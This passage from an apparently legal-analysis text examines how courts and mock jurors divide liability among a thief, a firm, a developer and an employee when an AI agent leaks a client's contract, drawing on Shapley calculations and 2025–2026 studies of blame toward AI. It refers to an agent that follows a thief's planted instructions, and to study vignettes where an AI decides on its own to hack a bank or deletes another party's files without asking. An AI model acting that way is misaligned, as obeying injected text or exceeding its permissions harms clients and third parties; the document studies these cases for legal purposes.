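The firm's bill would vary by almost 17,000 euros depending on the formula, and no further evidence about the leak would help a judge choose one.

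### What a different baseline does

The Shapley shares also depend on which contributors the investigator includes and what safer conduct replaces theirs. The second row of the table replaces the developer's original model with the 18% model from the earlier discussion of reasonable care, and assumes that this model's leak rate stays at 60% of the original's whatever else changes.

| What the calculation includes | Stranger | Firm | Developer | Employee |
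|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, with the 2% model as the alternative | 28.6% | 27.5% | 26.4% | 17.5% |
| All four, with the 18% model as the alternative | 34.9% | 33.4% | 11.2% | 20.4% |
| The employee's request treated as background | 35.0% | 33.3% | 31.7% | – |
| Only the two companies' carelessness | – | 51.7% | 48.3% | – |
| All four, plus the client's decision to send the firm its contract | 22.2% | 21.3% | 20.5% | 13.8% |

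In the second row, the employee's share rises by 3 points although the employee did nothing different. The developer still gets 11.2%, even though on that comparison it wasn't a factual cause on the balance of probabilities. In the last row, the missing 22.2% belongs to the client, so the victim would bear a larger share of the loss than the firm that failed to protect it.

The law can rule out the last row because the client breached no duty. But a court must then decide what each party ought to have done before the arithmetic can start.

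### How courts set the percentages

Section 8 of the American Law Institute's volume on apportionment lists two factors for assigning shares of responsibility. The first is the nature of each person's risk-creating conduct, including whether they knew about the risk, were indifferent to it or intended the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. The section has no formula for either factor and no method for weighing one against the other.

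Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a wrongdoer's share must be just and equitable in view of its responsibility for the damage, and English judges usually consider both blameworthiness and "causative potency" when they set it. In a Scottish case, *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a speeding driver hit a 13-year-old girl who had stepped out from behind her school minibus. The trial judge held the girl 90% responsible, the appeal court 70%, and the UK Supreme Court 50%. Lord Reed acknowledged that no such apportionment is demonstrably correct.

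Courts have a more exact method when a harm can be divided into parts. Suppose the firm discovered the leak but carelessly waited a week to tell the client, and the loss grew from 60,000 to 100,000 euros in that week. The delay caused only the last 40,000, and a court can limit liability for the delay to that amount. The court is measuring how much of the loss the delay caused, which Baron and colleagues distinguish from how much of a cause it was, so it doesn't need degrees of causation. Section 8 covers the part of the loss that can't be divided this way.

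The official commentary suggests considering how attenuated the causal connection is, when each person acted, and how the risks they created compare with the harm that occurred. Timing would weigh most heavily against the employee, who acted last but is probably the least to blame. Comparing risks with harm largely repeats the test for scope of liability, and a court that has reached this stage has already found the harm within the scope of the firm's and the developer's liability. Attenuation is the vaguest of the three. The developer is furthest from the leak in time and number of steps, but its model followed the thief's instructions.

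A court could instead use the replays and treat the probability of necessity as a measure of causal strength. This would be a stretch, since that probability measures only the court's confidence, and it would make little difference. Anyone whose probability is 50% or less isn't a factual cause, so the remaining probabilities lie between 50% and 100%, and the strongest cause would always count for less than twice the weakest. If a court gave the thief 50%, the firm 30% and the developer 20%, as in the earlier example of several liability, most of the gap between the thief and the developer would have to come from the nature of their conduct.

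The second factor does have a measurable meaning in a narrower comparison, between parties who were careless in similar ways, once a court has fixed the standard of care for each. Suppose the court decides that a careful developer would have supplied a model that leaked 14% of the time, and that the firm should have required approval. The developer is then only just a factual cause. A Shapley calculation for the two companies, again assuming that the better model's leak rate falls in proportion when the firm adds approval, gives the firm 72% and the developer 28%. With the 2% model as the standard, the split was almost even. The change reflects a real difference, because on these figures proper care by the firm would have prevented nearly every leak and proper care by the developer only about half. A judge could reasonably start from the Shapley shares, then raise the developer's if it had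 hidden its test results or the firm's if it had ignored a warning.

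## How people divide causation and fault in experiments

In American negligence trials, a jury usually sets the percentages of responsibility. The Restatement's two factors leave jurors wide discretion, so the client's recovery depends partly on how ordinary people think about causes and blame. Jurors may also blame the AI agent itself, which cannot pay. In two 2026 studies, members of the public judged invented cases of harm involving AI, rating how much each party caused the harm in one study and dividing up the fault in the other.

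### An AI that robs a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which an AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved, how well it could foresee the loss, and how likely the loss would have been without it. The last scale resembles the but-for test, and a low score means the participant judged the party necessary for the loss.

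In the first experiment, with 50 participants, a user asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides on its own to hack a bank. The AI's average causal rating was 80 and the user's was 42. Participants put the likelihood of the loss at 16 without the AI and 38 without the user. Their written explanations mentioned intent and foreseeability most often (26%), followed by autonomy (20%) and norm violation (18%).

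The second experiment, with 159 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself. The third, with 160, swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. The table gives the average causal ratings.

| Story | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 |
| A person asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 48 | 78 |
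| The AI tells a person to hack the bank | 84 | 56 |
| The AI asks for money and a person chooses to hack | 93 | 27 |

The user's rating dropped sharply once the AI chose the method, but letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. The employee in the mail case, who asked the agent to "deal with whatever needs doing", is most like the user in the second row. That user asked for nothing illegal and still received an average blame rating of 50, so a jury might blame an employee who was not careless.

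People also rated a human as more of a cause than an AI that did the same thing. A person who chose to hack the bank scored 93, and an AI that made the same choice scored 80. In the first row, the user scored higher than the AI even though the AI acted later and did the actual hacking. In earlier experiments with two human actors, people had usually seen the one closer to the harm as more of a cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to refuse an order. This fits Hart and Honoré's account, in which people trace a harm back to a free and deliberate human act.

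### A careless developer joins the story

The fourth experiment added a developer and included 159 participants in the analysis. In one version, the user ordered the hack, and the developer had learned in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it to beat competitors. In the other, the user only asked for money and then went grocery shopping, and the developer had skipped tests that might have revealed the problem.

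| Story | Party | Caused the loss | Deserves blame | Likelihood of the loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack, developer ignored its test results | User | 86 | 88 | 59 |
| | Developer | 78 | 78 | 29 |
| | AI | 54 | 49 | 24 |
| User asks for money, developer skipped the tests | User | 38 | 36 | 57 |
| | Developer | 82 | 82 | 28 |
| | AI | 73 | 68 | 19 |

The first version bears on whether a crime supersedes earlier carelessness. The user is a criminal who acts deliberately after the developer's mistake, yet participants gave the developer a causal rating of 78, not significantly below the criminal's 86. They blamed the criminal somewhat more, but didn't treat the crime as eliminating the developer's part. However, this developer knew of the specific danger, which makes its position worse than that of a developer that knew only that people plant instructions.

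Adding a careless developer to the story also seems to have lowered the ratings of the user who only asked for money. In the second experiment, this user had a causal rating of 51 and a blame rating of 50. With the developer included, these fell to 38 and 36, while the AI's ratings did not change significantly. The ratings of the user who ordered the hack hardly changed. The evidence for the drop is modest, since the two groups of participants were different and the result was only just significant. The stories also differed in other details. The newer one said that the user had left the AI unsupervised, though that should have raised the user's ratings if it had any effect.

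Participants' ratings of causation did not match their answers to the but-for question. When the user ordered the hack, participants ranked the user as the greatest cause, then the developer, then the AI. But they thought the loss would probably have happened even without the user (a rating of 59), and would have been much less likely without the developer or the AI. In the second experiment, which had no developer, the rating for the user was only 24. Perhaps participants thought somebody else would have misused an AI released in that state. A juror who thought the loss would probably have happened without the user, and who applied the but-for test strictly, would have to conclude that the user did not cause it. The NESS test fits participants' causal ratings better, because a possible replacement doesn't excuse the person who actually gave the order.

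### Splitting the AI into parts

In the last experiment, 160 participants read that the AI consisted of a language model, which planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which took the credentials and moved the money. When the user ordered the hack, participants rated the user 89 for causation, the tool 57 and the model 52, and the difference between the tool and the model was not significant. When the user only asked for money, they rated the tool 78, the model 69 and the user 25.

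The user in the second experiment did the same thing and scored 51. Nobody had told participants that the ratings had to add up to a fixed total, yet describing one system as two parts halved the user's rating. The tool alone scored about as much as the whole AI had before. Braham and van Hees's formula for causal shares gives a similar result, because a party's share depends on how many separate contributions one counts. The employee's lawyer would therefore benefit from describing the agent in detail at trial.

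The split roughly matches the one between the developer and the firm in the mail case. Participants rated the tool higher than the model, which might count slightly against the firm. But they were rating software, and they might judge the companies behind it quite differently.

### Where the AI's share of the fault goes

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American participants to act as jurors. They first learned a simplified law of negligence, under which conduct counts as fault if it was careless, was a but-for cause of the harm, and made that kind of harm foreseeable. Each then judged two of four invented lawsuits, all over a loss of $100,000. The lawsuits included one about a faked recording of a kidnapped woman, one about a weight-loss plan and one about a leaked manuscript.

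The fourth is most like the mail case. A restaurant owner gives an AI the password to a server he shares with a neighbour's electronics shop and asks it to fix his slow website. He doesn't mention the shop's data. The AI finds the server full and deletes old files without asking, most of them the shop's. The neighbour, who had ignored two emails recommending backups, sues the restaurant owner and the company that built and deployed the AI.

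In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. Among answers that passed an attention check, 97 of 389 allocations included some fault for the AI, and 36% of participants gave it some in at least one case. The AI received fault much more often in the manuscript and data cases (40% and 37% of allocations) than in the kidnapping and diet cases (16% and 10%), where the AI company had not contributed to the harm. Participants who attributed more of a mind to the AI systems they use were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

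In the second phase, the researchers told participants that an AI is not a legal person and had them divide the fault among the other three. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for what happens when some of the AI's share ends up with the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They measure it in two ways:

- The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take the AI's whole share, as an employer answers for an employee's fault. Leakage is the total increase in the victim's and the user's shares.
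- The proportional measure assumes that everybody's share should grow by the same factor. If the AI had *a*% of the fault, a party with *s*% should now have 100*s* / (100 − *a*). Leakage is the amount by which the victim and the user together exceed this.

Their example uses three participants who gave the same first answer in the manuscript case: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the deployer takes the AI's share, the victim has 10%, the deployer 55% and the user 35%. If all three shares grow in proportion, the split is about 12/47/41. The last two columns of the table below show what the victim could collect if the user had no money and the law reduced the award by the victim's own fault.

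| Second answer (victim/deployer/user) | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage | Collected if each defendant owes only its share | Collected under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/55/35 | None | None | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12/47/41 | 8 points | None | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25/30/45 | 25 points | 17 points | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The third participant lowered the deployer's share by 10 points just after learning that the AI could not bear any fault. The difference between the first and third answers is worth $25,000 to the victim under one rule and $15,000 under the other, though the facts are the same.

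On the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 (73%) of the 97 allocations that had blamed the AI. It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. On the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). That measure excludes two allocations that had given the AI all the fault, because they left no other shares to scale up. Both counts ignore very small changes.

The gap between 73% and 27% comes mostly from people who kept the other parties' shares in roughly the same proportions. Calling that a leak is a stretch, since American courts usually divide an insolvent party's share the same way. The 27% figure is better evidence that removing the AI distorts the result. It may still include people who changed their minds for other reasons, because the experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault again with the AI still on the list. Participants saw their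 earlier answers, so they had not simply forgotten them.

California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy might not prevent this, because a juror who privately thinks the agent was at fault still has to assign the agent's share to someone else. In the mail case, much of it could go to the employee.

### Agreement on the order, but not on the amounts

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors divide fault consistently. The researchers ranked the parties using participants' yes-or-no answers about whether each party caused the harm, intended it, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. For example, someone who should and could have prevented the harm ranks above someone who could have but had no duty to.

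When a participant saw two parties as unintentional causes, the higher-ranked one received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons in the second phase, against 58% when the same shares were shuffled at random. But when a participant had given identical answers about two parties, their shares were within 10 points only 37% of the time, against 27% by chance. So people were fairly consistent about who was more at fault but much less consistent about how much more, even though the size of the shares determines what each party pays. The judges in *Jackson v Murray* had the same difficulty setting the girl's share.

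### Telling jurors who will pay

In the third phase, participants learned how their percentages would translate into money and saw the results on a live calculator. A third of them learned rules under which payments change gradually. The others learned one rule with a sudden jump:

- under joint and several liability, a deployer with even 1% of the fault may have to pay for the user too;
- under a modified version, this happens only if the deployer has at least 51%;
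- under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault gets nothing;
- under a modified version, the victim gets nothing at 50% or more.

The researchers expected some jurors to adjust their percentages to help the victim, but few did. Among participants who learned a rule with a jump, 10 of 258 allocations crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the other group. The estimated increase in outcomes favourable to the victim ranged from 0.6 points for joint and several liability to 6.8 points for its modified version, and none of the four estimates was statistically significant. The pooled estimate was an increase of 3.9 points, which was barely significant.

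Jurors who moved a party's share of fault across a threshold seldom mentioned money. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, assuming that the company had led the user to think the manuscript would be safe, which the story didn't say. Another cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated their earlier reasons almost word for word.

The result is most convincing for joint and several liability. In 88% of the relevant allocations the deployer had no fault, so a juror who wanted to help the victim needed to assign it only one point. The test of contributory negligence was weaker, because only 23% of the allocations were close enough to the threshold to tempt a juror to change them.

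### An exception for generative AI

Based on these results, Nguyen and colleagues propose that states that have given up joint and several liability restore it for cases where two or more parties carelessly deployed or used a generative AI system and unintentionally caused a single indivisible harm. Users usually have less money than deployers, so when blame shifts from the AI to the user, the victim may never collect that share. The experiment also suggests that jurors would not find an innocent deployer at fault just to reach its money. Precedents include Nevada and Oregon law, which keeps joint and several liability for some kinds of pollution, and the European Union's product liability directive.

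Nguyen and colleagues concede that the exception would not address blame that shifts only to the victim, and that it could burden small companies. It would also put users at risk, because a restaurant owner with savings could have to pay the AI company's share if the company went bankrupt, even if part of his own share was blame that belonged to the AI.

Read literally, the exception might not help the client in the mail case, because it covers harms that result from unintentional acts and the thief acted on purpose. If it did apply to the firm and the developer, a court would still have to decide whether they owe the thief's share or only each other's. This proposal has no rule for that, though section 14 of the Restatement does.

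### Ratings compared with percentages

In the bank stories, the AI that chose to commit a crime got an average blame rating of about 74, while most mock jurors gave the AI no fault at all. Much of the difference comes from how the questions were asked. A participant who rates an AI on its own scale can blame it without blaming anyone else less, but a juror who gives it 15% of the fault has 15 points fewer to give the others. The mock jurors had also just learned a legal definition of fault, and the AIs they judged had made mistakes or produced material that people misused, rather than choosing to commit a crime.

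Both studies found that a party's score depends on who else is on the list. Adding a developer or splitting the AI lowered the user's rating, and removing the AI often raised the user's percentage. Some increase in the percentages is unavoidable because they must total 100. The drop in ratings is more surprising, since participants could have left the user's rating unchanged. A defendant's lawyer therefore has good reason to argue about who is listed on the verdict form, as well as what each party did.

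Neither study reproduces a real jury, because every participant decided alone, from about a page of agreed facts, without hearing lawyers or witnesses. The mock jurors all had university degrees and had passed a test on the law, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. A real jury might apply the definitions less carefully, or more carefully after a long discussion.

### Planted messages and separate companies

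Neither study included an injected message. The criminal in the bank stories gives the AI an order openly, as its user. The kidnapping case has a scammer whom the police never find, but he uses a fake recording that a fan made and shared online, and he sends nothing to any AI. He was also missing from the list of parties. The average split was close to the one the researchers had designed, with 80% for the fan, 20% for the victims and nothing for the AI company. If a court left the thief off the form in the mail case, the remaining parties would likewise divide the thief's fault, and the employee might get much of it.

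Neither study put a separate developer and deployer in the same case. Carro and Lagnado include a developer but no deployer. Nguyen and colleagues treat the two as one party because both are likely to be corporations that can divide responsibility between themselves by contract. That is reasonable for two large companies, but less so when the deployer is a small firm that has to accept the developer's terms.

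In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025) had 298 participants read about a patient who harms herself a few hours after using a mental health service that a clinician had recommended. The service was either an AI therapist or a human one. Participants' ratings of causation and blame did not differ significantly between the AI therapist and its developer, however caring the AI had been. But when a human therapist was uncaring, participants held the therapist more responsible than the therapist's trainer. People seem to connect a developer with its AI more closely than a trainer with a trainee.

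When the AI followed a script or was uncaring, participants rated it as more of a cause than the clinician, but did not blame it significantly more. However, the clinician only recommended the service and had no control over how the AI worked, whereas the firm in the mail case chose its agent's permissions.

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) separated more of the roles. Across its experiments, 780 participants read about a hospital's AI that wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. They rated the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it. Ratings were almost the same whether the nurse had to approve each decision or could only step in when necessary, but ratings of all three human parties changed a lot when the nurse had no part in the decisions. For the firm, this suggests that jurors may care about whether anyone could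 have stopped the email, but not much about whether the agent needed permission to send it.

Participants put more responsibility on the designers and the board when the AI's design ignored the reasons that mattered to the people in charge, or when nobody properly understood the system. Their rating of the nurse, who was closest to the harm, stayed the same. The designers and the board have similar roles to the developer and the firm, but the designers were the hospital's own staff. The hospital would normally pay for either group's mistake, so these ratings can't show how jurors would divide a loss between two companies.
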